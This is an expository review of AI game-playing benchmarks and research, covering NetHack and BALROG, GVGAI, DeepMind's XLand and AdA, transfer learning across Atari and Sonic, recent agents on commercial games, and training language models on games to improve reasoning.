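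BALROG has six environments. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions such as going to a blue ball, a task that a person masters in seconds. TextWorld consists of text adventures, Crafter is a simplified relative of *Minecraft*, and Baba Is AI has puzzles whose rules the player changes by pushing words around. MiniHack consists of short tasks built from NetHack's parts. The sixth environment is NetHack itself, but the agent receives a text description and a map of characters instead of the numerical grid.

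To avoid the problems with the in-game score, Paglieri and colleagues measured progress with records of human games. They calculated how often people went on to win after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level, which rises as the hero gains experience. The model receives the higher of the two figures:

progress = max(P(win | dungeon level reached), P(win | experience level reached))

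The start of the game counts as 0% and ascending as 100%. Scores for the first few levels are bunched close to 0%, because most people who reach those levels never win. The scale also relies on depth meaning the same for a model as for a person. A model that hurries down the stairs with a weak hero gets the same score as people who arrived well equipped. Küttler and colleagues showed that this can happen when the monks they trained only to explore got slightly deeper than those trained on the score, with less experience.

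The best model in the first results was OpenAI's o1-preview, with average progress of 1.57% over five games. Several models scored zero. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended at dungeon level 3. Agents trained in 2020 to play monks got deeper on average, after a billion steps of training. The same models did much better on the easier environments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average over all six, at 32.6%. Adding images often lowered scores. GPT-4o's average, for example, fell from 32.3% to 22.6%.

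The most interesting finding was what Paglieri and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap". Models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving would be fatal. They also knew that rotten food can kill, yet often died from eating it. They died from overeating too, even when the prompt advised against it.

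Some of this may be due to the harness. BALROG had the model choose one action at a time, showed it only its last 16 observations, and gave it no tools for taking notes. A player with such a short memory would struggle to follow a long plan. But a model does not need to remember earlier turns to avoid food it knows is dangerous, so the harness cannot explain the whole gap.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on NetHack, still uses BALROG's measure as its main sign of human-like progress, although a model had reached the top of the scale by then.

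### The first win by a language model

In January 2026, the blogger Kenny built a harness for NetHack and tried several models in it, but they struggled. On September 21, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack 3.6.7 on a public server after 37,140 turns. Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) describes this as the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent.

It was the third attempt, and the first had come close. Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny didn't write or read any of the code, despite having expected success to depend on a carefully handmade harness. The harness kept the agent's memory in files, let it send several actions at once and left tedious parts of the game to helper programs. These programs resemble AutoAscend's routines, except that the model wrote them itself.

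The win shows that the gap between knowing and doing no longer prevents AI from finishing the game. It does not meet the 2020 definition of solving NetHack, which requires ten consecutive wins with random heroes. Astra won one game in three as a dwarven Valkyrie. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins by bots and AI models so far as narrow escapes that involved lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

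Their company, Antithesis, makes software that tests other programs by exploring their possible states. In November 2026, it reported that its system, working with AI agents, can find a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. People or AI agents describe part of how to play, and the system finds the rest by searching. This differs from playing a single game to the end, because the search can abandon a line of play in which the hero dies and try another. Küttler and colleagues' rules against reloading saved positions would exclude this method.

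### Are written guides a flaw or a fair resource?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that BALROG is hard to solve by memorisation because a model is unlikely to meet the same dungeon twice. This is true of memorising sequences of moves. The one notable way around it is to predict the dungeon, as a bot called *SWAGGINZZZ* did in 2019. After a human had spent six minutes looking for a fountain, the bot worked out the game's random numbers on a cluster of rented computers and ascended in 2,087 turns. Ryan and colleagues note that the weakness it exploited did not last long.

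But a new dungeon still contains the same krakens, cans of grease and cursed items, and the wiki describes them all. A model can therefore know a lot about a dungeon that nobody has ever seen. On Chollet's view, this undermines the test. If an agent has read that a mirror kills Medusa, killing her that way is no evidence that it could have discovered the method itself, and discovering secrets is much of what makes NetHack hard. Agents also become difficult to compare, since a network that starts with random weights has to learn from its own deaths what a language model has read.

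One argument for allowing guides is that human players use them. Many consult the wiki, and Ryan and colleagues call reading the source code "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts. If the human standard includes this help, it seems odd to deny it to machines. Using written knowledge is also arguably a useful ability, and Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions might encourage teams to exploit the wiki or the source code. Küttler and colleagues add that the guides can give only general advice. A walkthrough of a game with fixed maps, such as *Pokémon*, can list every turn to take, but a NetHack guide can't do this because the maps change with each game.

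The early BALROG results support this second argument, since models that could answer questions about NetHack still made almost no progress in the game. Applying the advice is a separate ability, and NetHack is a good test of it because the agent has to pursue a plan over tens of thousands of turns while the situation keeps changing. Guides are fair to use in such a test, provided that the tester reports what the agent could read. They are a flaw if the aim is to measure how quickly an agent learns unfamiliar rules. Removing the wiki during the test would not help much, because a language model may already have learned its contents in training.

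A new version of the game partly remedies this. NetHack 5.0 came out in May 2026 with 442,901 lines of code, according to *The Teleport Contest* (2026), and guides written before then cannot cover everything it adds. But the code is public, so an agent with internet access could read the new rules.

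## General Video Game AI and XLand: games with unseen rules

NetHack's dungeons change but its rules don't, so people can write guides to it. If the rules are also new, nobody can have written a guide, and the agent has to find out during the test what its actions do. The General Video Game AI competition tested this by ranking agents on games that the entrants had never seen. In XLand, a simulated world built by DeepMind, a program generates a practically unlimited number of new tasks. DeepMind's agents did well on unseen XLand tasks, but their training tasks came from the same generator, which makes it hard to say how general their learning was.

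### Programs that read the rules

An earlier contest, held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2005, gave programs the rules so that they did not have to discover them. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes the competition, which was open to any computer system and offered a $10,000 prize. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play, then had to play without human help. According to *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013), the contest revived interest in general problem solving among researchers who had mostly built specialised champion programs.

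A program given the full rules can calculate exactly which moves are legal and what each one leads to. The competition therefore tested how well a program reasons from rules, not whether it can discover them.

### Hidden games in a short description language

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, which began in 2014, uses simple two-dimensional arcade games and does not show agents the written rules. *General Video Game AI* (2018) explains that the organisers wanted to make it impossible for researchers to tune an agent to one game. Researchers submit their agents first, and the organisers then rank them on a set of unseen games.

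This requires a steady supply of new games. The organisers write them in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul, one of the researchers who had proposed testing AI on games written in a compact language, first turned into working software. By 2020 the collection had more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020). One text file defines the game and another lays out a level. The main part of a simple key-and-door game might look like this:

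```
SpriteSet
  door > Door
  key > Immovable
  enemy > RandomNPC
  avatar > MovingAvatar
    nokey >
    withkey >
InteractionSet
  nokey key > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True
  nokey door > stepBack
  door withkey > killSprite scoreChange=1
  avatar enemy > killSprite
TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=door limit=0 win=True
  SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
```

The first block lists the kinds of object and how they move. The player's character, the avatar, comes in two versions, one with the key and one without. Each line of the second block names two kinds of object and what happens to the first when they touch. An avatar without the key cannot pass through the door until it touches the key and turns into the other version. In the last block, the player wins when no door is left and loses when no avatar is left.

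Swapping two words, so that the last interaction reads "enemy avatar", would let the player kill the enemy by touching it. The game would look the same on screen, but an agent that had learned to avoid enemies in other games would have to notice that the rule had changed.

### Planning ahead or learning from mistakes

The competition has separate tracks for planning and learning. In the planning track, an agent receives a forward model, software that calculates what the game would do next after any action. In the learning track, it has no such model and, according to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018), must learn by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) reports that learning agents receive a picture of the current screen.

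A planning agent can discover an unseen rule by simulating a walk into an enemy, seeing that the avatar dies, and choosing another move in the real game. It can do this in every new game with the same search program, without remembering anything from one move to the next. A learning agent has to die in the real game to get the same information, and then work out that the enemy, and not something else on the screen, caused the death.

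Planning has limits too. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves and nearly 10 million of ten. If the key is thirty moves away and brings no points, a simple search may never reach the reward. Many of the games also include chance events, so a simulated future is only one of several that could happen.

A high score in the planning track is therefore evidence of good general search, while the learning track comes closer to testing what Chollet asks about, which is how quickly a system picks up something new. Some researchers have tried to combine planning and learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* mentions that Braylan and Miikkulainen had a program learn its own forward model on 30 of the games.

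Researchers still use the planning games. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) uses them to test methods for finding the best of many agents, because scores vary widely and running every agent dozens of times on every game is slow.

### XLand: generated worlds and goals

A few hundred hand-written games are too few to train a large network that should cope with any new one. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) presented XLand, where a program assembles each task from three parts:

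- **A world.** The program arranges floor tiles and ramps into a three-dimensional landscape and adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts.
- **A goal for each player.** Goals combine simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something, with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)).
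- **The other players.** These range from one that never moves to agents that have already trained.

The agent sees the world in first person and receives its own goal in coded form. It earns one point for every step at which the goal is satisfied, up to 900 in two minutes. An unseen task has a new goal and a new place, but the physics and controls never change. The agent therefore does not have to discover its goal or the physics of the world.

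Most random tasks are far too easy or far too hard to be useful for training, so the program tries each one ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores highly, the agent nearly always beats the random player, and the random player does badly. One possible setting would reject any task on which the agent ever scores more than 450 points, and would require the agent to beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. As the agent improves, it scores too highly on old tasks for them to be accepted, and it starts to beat the random player reliably on harder ones.

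Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. From time to time they replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a better one, slightly altering the copy's thresholds. They repeated this process for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. Without the filter, the score that agents exceeded on 90% of games fell by about 65%.

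The final agent scored some points on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for people, for example because they required an unwilling opponent to pick something up. This is an easy standard to meet, since scoring on one step out of 900 is enough. A more demanding test used 42 tasks that people had designed, including capture the flag and king of the hill, and the agent averaged 585 points.

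The agent played the hand-made tasks competently but not always cleverly. In a version of rock, paper, scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for the yellow one. The agent learned to steal it, but did not look for the purple sphere, which would have beaten yellow.

### AdA: discovering hidden rules

DeepMind's next version, XLand 2.0, made the rules of the world vary too. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used it to train AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. A rule in XLand 2.0 has a condition and a result:

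near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

When the sphere comes within a metre of the cube, both disappear and the two objects on the right appear. To make a task, the program picks a goal and then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to create the objects it needs. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects, as well as dead-end rules that can destroy something essential. Finally, it selects which parts of the rules to hide. The agent may see a rule in full, see it with some objects or the condition blanked out, or know only that a rule exists.

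AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state. The agent's memory carries over to the next trial and is cleared only when the task changes. Its choice of action can be written as:

action at step t ~ π(everything observed, done and earned so far; θ)

Here π is the policy and θ denotes the network's weights, which stay fixed during the test. The agent's behaviour can still change from one trial to the next because the record of what has happened gets longer. DQN, by contrast, can change its behaviour only through many small updates to its weights.

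During training, AdA earned points over up to six trials of the same task. This favours agents that use an early trial to find out which objects combine and then apply that knowledge in later trials. In this process, called meta-reinforcement learning, the weights are adjusted slowly over billions of steps until the network can learn quickly without further adjustment.

The network needs a good memory for this. AdA uses a Transformer, the type of network that language models use, which can draw on about 1,800 past steps, enough for six of the longest trials. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed number of values, did not adapt. In Alchemy, an earlier test whose hidden rules inspired those in XLand 2.0, a smaller Transformer did only marginally better than a random strategy.

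Bauer and colleagues also adapted the level-replay method that Jiang and colleagues had tested on Procgen. Their version counts the agent's prediction errors only in the last trial, because errors in early trials may just mean that the agent is still exploring.

### One task, trial by trial

In a hand-made task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world does not contain one. There are two hidden rules, which have this form:

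touching(object 1, object 2) → black cube

touching(object 3, object 2) → nothing

One pair of objects makes the cube, but the other pair vanishes, which makes the task impossible until the next trial. The agent can drop from ledges but not climb back up, so mistakes are hard to undo, and walls block much of the view. Bauer and colleagues show an example in which AdA solved the task on its second attempt.

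| Trial | Experience of the task | What AdA did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Brought the wrong pair together, and both objects vanished | 0 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | Combined the right pair and picked up the black cube | 13 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | Repeated the solution more efficiently | 16 |

The third score is higher because the agent earns points for as long as it holds the cube, so reaching it sooner earns more points. AdA's average score over many attempts at this task also rose with the number of trials. After eight trials, it was close to the score of a version that had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

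Bauer and colleagues call this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", a description based on watching the agent, which does appear to test an idea and then drop it. In one respect AdA explored less deliberately than a person might. It knew how many trials remained, yet its score in the first trial was the same whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that planned its exploration might give up some points early when it had many trials left.

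### Held-out tasks and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks, excluding any whose combination of goal and rules was in the training set. They scaled the scores so that 1 equaled the best result of a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks.

| | First trial | After 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score exceeded on 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

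The second row is more informative because the agent scored almost nothing at first on its weaker tasks, so most of what it achieved there came from experience gained during the test. The 13 trials were also more than double the most it had ever had in training.

For the comparison with people, 100 players tried 30 hand-made tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person played each task for a set number of trials, from one to eight. Both people and AdA scored higher with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly. One task, with all its rules visible, required combining eight objects on top of a narrow plateau. AdA could solve it but people could not, probably because it required precise control. Some players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the results are better evidence of how people and AdA improved with more trials than of how well each scored overall.

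The paper's claim that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans" applies only to the minutes after training. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years at the speed it acts. The people had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects.

### General learning or coverage of the generator?

AdA cannot have memorised the answers to its test tasks. XLand 2.0 can produce at least 10^40 combinations of goals and rules, and the largest training pool had 500,000 of them, each playable in 50,000 worlds. AdA also could not have relied on one good routine. DeepMind built four tasks that look identical at the first step, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules, so the agent can find out which task it is in only by acting. In one it must bring together two objects of the same colour, in another it must trigger three rules, and in a third two of the three rules are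 dead ends.

Stooke and colleagues also tested their 2021 agent in a world that the generator could not produce, where the target was on a higher floor and there was no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze it in place with a gadget and walked up. They acknowledge that it may have been throwing things out of habit rather than looking for a way up, but it did use the slab once it was there.

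AdA could also learn from watching. When an expert controlled its character for the first trial, AdA often did better in later trials, although its training had included no demonstrations.

The case for coverage starts from how much the tasks have in common. Every rule in XLand 2.0 replaces some objects with others when a simple condition holds, and the objects come in three colours and four shapes. AdA has encountered rules of this form billions of times, so it only has to work out which objects and conditions a new task uses. The number of possible combinations is huge, but that does not make the form of the rules any broader.

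AdA's failures fit this explanation. In a task called Spacer Tool, the agent must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the agent has to push them with a third object. People solved the task, but AdA did not, even with an expert demonstration. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The version with further training on the hand-made tasks also failed, so the task may be hard for reasons other than rarity.

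The training experiments can support either view. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks beat otherwise identical agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. When the generator used only an empty room, enlarging the network beyond a certain size made the results worse. A sceptic can say that the agents were learning the range of tasks the generator can produce, and that their ability doesn't extend beyond it. The reply is that any learner, including a person, gets its general abilities from varied experience, so we should expect more variety to help.

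The two sides are partly discussing different abilities. AdA's results on held-out draws are good evidence that it can learn, within a minute or two, which rules of a familiar kind apply, but they provide little evidence about how it handles unfamiliar kinds of rules. The hand-made tasks test that better, and the results there are mixed. DeepMind's own researchers also designed those tasks, using the generator's objects and rules, so the tasks do not meet Bellemare and colleagues' requirement for Atari that an independent party make the games.

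Letting a neural network create the worlds can broaden the training. Genie 3, another DeepMind system, generates three-dimensional worlds from a written description or a picture. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports that the company's game-playing agent SIMA 2 completed tasks in such worlds that it had not seen before. However, a new world may still follow familiar rules. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 went back to making games by hand so that no generator could supply the training data.

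## Transfer between games: what a network trained on some games can do in others

AdA learned new rules within minutes, but the same generator produced its training and test tasks. Other researchers have studied whether training on one game helps with another that has different graphics, controls and goals. On Atari, earlier training sped up learning in some new games, made little difference in others and slowed learning in a few. Since 2025, agents trained on more than a hundred games have made progress in games they had not trained on. Some of these agents started from models already trained on huge amounts of text and images, so it is hard to tell how much the other games contributed.

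### How researchers measure transfer

To test transfer, researchers train two networks of the same design on game B, one of which has already trained on game A. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes three ways to compare them. The jumpstart is the difference in their scores before any training on B. The time to threshold is how much training on B each network needs to reach a chosen score. The third measure compares their scores once both have stopped improving.

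These measures can disagree. Suppose that three identical networks practise game B and get these invented scores:

| Practice on game B | No earlier training | Game A first | Game C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 million frames | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 million frames | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 million frames | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| 4 million frames | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Training on game A gives a jumpstart of 10 points and cuts the practice needed to reach 60 points from 3 million frames to 2 million. It does not raise the final score, so the last row alone would show no transfer. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that using only one measure can bias a comparison. Training on game C leaves the network 30 points behind at the end. This is negative transfer, in which earlier training makes a network worse at the new game than it would be without that training.

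*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) defines a transfer score as a network's average score over the whole practice period, expressed as a percentage of the average for the network that started from scratch. In the example, the transfer score is 53/36, or 147%, after game A and 20/36, or 56%, after game C.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count training on the earlier game. A network might train on game A for 10 million frames and then need 2 million more to reach 60 points in game B, while a network trained only on game B needs 3 million. If both games count, the first network needed 12 million frames, four times as many as the second. Ignoring the earlier training makes sense if one trained network will go on to learn many games.

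### Early experiments on Atari

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, had a single network learn 13 Atari games by imitating expert DQNs, each of which had trained on one game. The experts' Q-values covered very different ranges in different games, which made them hard to copy directly. The researchers therefore converted them into probabilities:

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/τ)

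The sum is over all actions a′ available in the game, and τ controls how strongly the expert favours its best action. The imitating network learned to match these probabilities. A second version also learned to predict the experts' internal representations of the screen.

Parisotto and colleagues then replaced the last layer of the network and trained the network as an ordinary DQN on each of seven new games. The control was the same network with random weights. The table gives the scores for the version that matched only the probabilities.

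| New game | Scratch, 3 million frames | Pretrained, 3 million frames | Scratch, 10 million frames | Pretrained, 10 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 29 | 216 | 259 | 311 |
| *Video Pinball* | 6,780 | 95,949 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| *Star Gunner* | 928 | 978 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| *Krull* | 6,576 | 6,838 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| *Road Runner* | 16,263 | 19,483 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| *Gopher* | 1,360 | 1,362 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
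| *Robotank* | 9.8 | 11.0 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

The large gains in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* probably came from *Pong*, one of the 13 training games. In all three, the player has to keep a ball in play with a paddle, so a network that can already find the ball has less to learn. The earlier training slowed learning in *Robotank*, the only first-person 3D game.

Neither version of the method was better in every game. The second version reached 18,111 points in *Star Gunner* after 3 million frames, about 20 times the score of a network trained from scratch, but its final score in *Breakout* was lower than that of a network trained from scratch. Scores fluctuated during training, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The researchers stopped training on the original games after 4 million frames per game because longer training hurt transfer, probably through overfitting.

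Rusu and colleagues addressed another problem. Training a network on a new game changes its weights, so it may lose what it learned from the old one. Their progressive network freezes the old network and adds a new one beside it. Each layer of the new network receives input from both:

new layer = f(W × previous layer of the new network + U × previous layer of the old network)

W and U are weights that the new network learns, and f turns negative values into zero. The new network can use the old one's features where they help and ignore them otherwise.

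The researchers trained networks on *Pong*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest* and tested them on 12 other Atari games chosen at random. They also tested altered versions of *Pong*, such as ones with a flipped picture or a white background. The table gives median transfer scores, where 100% means no better than starting from scratch.

| Method | Altered *Pong* | Other Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer | 7% | 21% |
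| Retrain the whole network | 160% | 110% |
| Add a new network beside a random one | 131% | 95% |
| Progressive network, one earlier game | 169% | 112% |
| Progressive network, three earlier games | Not tested | 116% |

The third row controls for size, because a progressive network is larger than an ordinary one and might learn faster for that reason alone. On the other Atari games, the extra size did not help, so the gain came from what the old network had learned. On altered *Pong*, the extra size accounts for part of the gain.

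The typical gain on other Atari games was small, but results varied between games. Progressive networks helped in 8 of the 12 games and hurt in 2. The worst results came from networks that used only the old visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that these features may be good enough for a mediocre strategy, which the network then fails to improve on.

### New levels of Sonic

Atari games may be too different for training on some to help much with others, so OpenAI tested transfer between closely related levels. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and kept 11 of them for testing. The test levels had new layouts but mostly familiar objects and backgrounds.

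An agent could practise each test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play. It earned up to 9,000 points for reaching the end of the level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Its result was its average score over all that practice, which rewards fast learning.

| Agent | From scratch | After training on the other 47 levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |

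Earlier training more than doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%. PPO's gain looks large partly because PPO scored so poorly when trained from scratch. A simple program scored 1,904 by ignoring the screen and repeating button presses that had scored well. Four people averaged 7,438 after two hours on the training levels and an hour on each test level.

The PPO agent's score on the test levels stopped rising after about 50 million steps of pretraining, though its score on the training levels was still going up. It had begun to overfit, like the agents trained on too few CoinRun levels.

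OpenAI then ran a public contest, with a final on 11 new levels made by experienced level designers. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the winning team pretrained a version of PPO and scored 4,692. The runner-up scored 4,446 with a tuned version of Rainbow that started from scratch, having found that training on the other levels first made its agent worse. Careful tuning helped about as much as earlier experience, even between levels of the same series.

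### One network for many games

A network that plays dozens of games may have learned a separate strategy for each, and nothing it could use in a new one. *IMPALA* (2018) reports on a single network trained on all 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each. Its median score was 59.7% of the human tester's. Its mean was 177%, compared with 958% for separate networks of the same design. The experiment is evidence that one network can learn many games, though with a lower mean score than separate networks. It doesn't show whether skill carries over to a new game, because the network was tested only on games it had trained on.

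Training one network on many tasks worked better when the tasks had more in common. On 30 tasks set in the same kind of 3D world, a single IMPALA network averaged 46.5% of human level, while separate networks for each task averaged 44.5%, with each task's score capped at 100%.

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues tested both sharing and transfer with Gato, a single network that could write text, caption images, control a robot arm and play games. Gato beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44.

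To test transfer, the researchers removed *Boxing* from the training data and then gave the network a limited number of demonstrations of the game. They compared networks that had first been trained on all the other data, on other Atari games only, on text and images only, or on nothing. The network with no earlier training seemed to do best, and the researchers suspect this is because *Boxing* looks too different from the rest of the data. Training on all the other data worked best in two control tasks that did not involve images, one of which was swinging a pole upright. *Boxing* is only one game, but the result shows that a large and varied training set does not guarantee transfer.

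Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, got more encouraging results on five new games. They trained a network on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games, at every stage from beginner to expert, to predict the total reward still to come, the next action and the next reward.

A network that imitated these recordings directly would also copy the beginners' mistakes. During play, the program therefore favours high totals that are still plausible, by giving each possible total R this score:

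log P(R) + 10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

P(R) is the network's estimate of how likely the total R is, and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest totals allowed. The network then chooses an action that fits the selected total. The network's interquartile mean score over the 41 games was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recordings. Networks trained on a single game still did better.

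The five new games were *Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*. Lee and colleagues gave the network 1% of the recordings of each game. They also pretrained networks with four other methods, and all five methods beat training from scratch on the same small sample.

The network trained from scratch used CQL, one of the five pretraining methods, so the comparison is fair for CQL, and it shows that earlier games helped. The decision transformer did best, but it was not compared with one trained from scratch, so some of its lead may come from a better learning method. The task was also easier than learning a new game alone, because a DQN had already explored the game and recorded the results.

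### Why so little carried over

Differences in graphics are one obstacle to transfer. When Rusu and colleagues moved a network from *Pong* to a mirror image of *Pong*, it could reuse its filters for finding the ball and paddles, but it had to relearn most of the next stage, which turns their positions into moves, because everything was now on the other side. Two different Atari games have much less in common than *Pong* and its mirror image.

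Differences in controls can also hinder transfer. The paddle moves up and down in *Pong* but from side to side in *Breakout*, and Rusu and colleagues thought this difference might be insurmountable. Parisotto and colleagues' *Breakout* result suggests that a network can overcome it, at least if it has trained on 12 other games as well as *Pong*.

Games also differ in the size of their rewards. If a network learns two games at once, and one gives a single point where the other gives hundreds, the game with the larger rewards can dominate training. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues recorded every reward as −1, 0 or +1. This puts the games on one scale but removes the difference between small and large rewards, as DQN's cap on rewards did in *Bowling*.

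More transfers when these differences disappear. *Kinetix* (2024) describes an agent that trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated physics tasks, all with the same basic rules. When it then practised on held-out tasks, it generally learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Before practising, it failed difficult hopping and walking tasks. After practice it could complete both reliably, which the agents trained from scratch could not do. In one task with large obstacles, the earlier training slowed it down.

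### Agents trained on many commercial games

Recent agents avoid some of the problems with Atari. Computer games are played with the same keyboard and mouse inputs, and many use the same keys for similar actions. *GameWorld* (2026) notes that Game-TARS, a recent agent, expresses all its actions as keyboard and mouse inputs. Many agents also start from a vision-language model trained on text and images. It can recognise a door in many artistic styles and read the instructions on the screen, while a network with random weights has to learn from rewards that a door matters.

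This makes transfer more likely but harder to measure. A game may be missing from an agent's gameplay recordings even though the underlying model was trained on a walkthrough of it. To isolate the effect of training on other games, researchers have to compare the agent with the same model without that training.

*NitroGen* (2026) trained a network to imitate players' actions in 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, using software to work out what those actions were. In unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of networks trained from scratch. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. It is also the largest gain, not the typical one.

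*Game-TARS* (2025) tested its agent on unseen 3D browser games, a version of *Doom* and a simple 3D simulator. The agent played about as well as people or better in most of the browser games. These scores are the best of five runs, which overstates how well an unreliable agent usually plays. An agent that finishes a game in 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of finishing at least once in five.

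Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) is an agent for 3D games built on the company's Gemini models. The original SIMA followed instructions, and the new version is also meant to play alongside a person. According to *GameWorld*, DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in environments it had not trained on. Success there is evidence that the system as a whole can cope with a new game, but Gemini's general knowledge may account for much of that success.

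*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that sees only the screen and was trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. It completed the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours. It also completed the story of the game's expansion, *Phantom Liberty*, which was not in its training data, and made hours of progress in unseen games such as *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*.

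The expansion uses the same controls and combat as the original game, so it is closer to a set of new levels than to a new game. The other two are better tests of transfer. But Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that the agent is built on Qwen3.5-9B, an existing Alibaba model. Hours of progress in a new game do not measure how much training on the 134 games added to what that model could already do.

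Lumine 2's failures suggest that basic control carries over to new games. Zou found that control was no longer the main limit, and that the agent repeatedly had trouble remembering earlier events and learning from them during play. Moving, aiming and fighting are similar in many games, so an agent can learn them in advance. It has to learn what is peculiar to a new game while playing it, and Chollet's measure of intelligence is about this kind of learning.

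### From simple games to mathematics

Some researchers train language models on simple games, hoping to improve their reasoning on other tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) introduced ViGaL, a method that uses reinforcement learning on games such as *Snake* and *Rotation* to train a model that accepts images. The training included no mathematics, yet the model's scores rose significantly on mathematics tests and on tests covering several subjects. Reinforcement learning worked better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Different games improved different skills, which is some evidence that the content of the games matters.

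*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play zero-sum games against themselves, and concludes in its title that this "incentivizes reasoning". It tested the models on problems ranging from school competition mathematics to graduate-level science.

After game training, a model may score higher on such tests because it formats its answers better rather than because of skill at the game. If a model solves 60% of the problems but the grading program cannot read one in ten of its correct answers, it scores 54%. Learning to present its answers properly would raise its score to 60% with no improvement in reasoning. SPIRAL partly controlled for this by putting worked examples in the original model's prompt but not in the trained models' prompts.

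Another possibility is that the model learns to reason for longer. A model that has learned to work through more steps before each move in *Snake* may do the same with a mathematics problem, and so get more answers right. This gain would be useful, but any training that encouraged longer answers might produce it.

The benefit could also come from reinforcement learning in general. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models trained for mathematical reasoning. Those trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also did well in other subjects, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning did not. If training on mathematics can produce broad gains, broad gains after training on *Snake* are weak evidence that games are especially useful for training.

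A stronger experiment would train separate copies of one model on games, mathematics and code, and compare them on the same new problems with the same limit on answer length. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses this design. Comparing only with the untrained model, as many studies do, cannot rule out any of the three explanations.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained a language model on small versions of *Sokoban* or *Tetris*. Training on *Sokoban* improved its results on larger boards, in other games and in planning tasks. Neither game helped with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or BIRD, which tests database queries. These results are consistent with the model having learned to reason about space and plan moves, and they conflict with the idea that training on any game improves reasoning in general.

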